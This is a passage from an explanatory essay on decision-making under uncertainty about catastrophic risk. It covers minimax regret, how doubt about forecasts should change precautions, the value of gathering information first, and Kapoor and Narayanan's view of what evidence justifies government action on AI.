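The rule favours the cheap precaution, whereas a stricter rule that considers only the worst case would favour the expensive one. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), choices based on the worst case are often too conservative.

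Under either rule, someone still has to judge which forecast probabilities are reasonable enough to include. If the government also took seriously a forecaster who said 25 per cent, the largest regret from the cheap precaution would rise to £51 billion, and the government would choose the expensive one instead.

Doubt about a model can even be a reason to do more. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) worked out the best climate policy under each of 100 versions of a model, then looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Allowing for the uncertainty led to a policy with faster emissions cuts.

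### When doubt should change the decision

Doubt should change what we do if it lowers the probability so far that a precaution is no longer worthwhile. In the example, if a sceptic persuades the government to lower its estimate from 20 to 12 per cent, both precautions are still worthwhile. A smaller drop, from 12 to 8 per cent, would rule out the expensive one.

Doubt can also be a reason to find out more before acting. Suppose the government thinks 2 and 20 per cent are equally likely to be right, so its overall estimate is 11 per cent. Leaving the cheap precaution aside, it can expect to gain £5 billion from taking the expensive one immediately. If a £1 billion study would reveal the right figure, the government could take the precaution only if it was 20 per cent, and its expected gain after paying for the study would be £24 billion. But this works only if the catastrophe doesn't happen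 during the study and the precaution is still available afterwards.

How much doubt should count also depends on the kind of action proposed. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments sometimes have to act before harm occurs. They ask for a stronger justification when a measure restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, a government needs better evidence to ban a model than to fund research or screen orders for synthetic DNA. That seems right, although people who think AI may kill them can object that its makers are imposing a risk on them without their consent.

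Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts are a good reason for a government not to ban AI models just because a group of forecasters put the risk at 10 per cent, but they don't justify planning as though the risk were zero, which would also be a guess.
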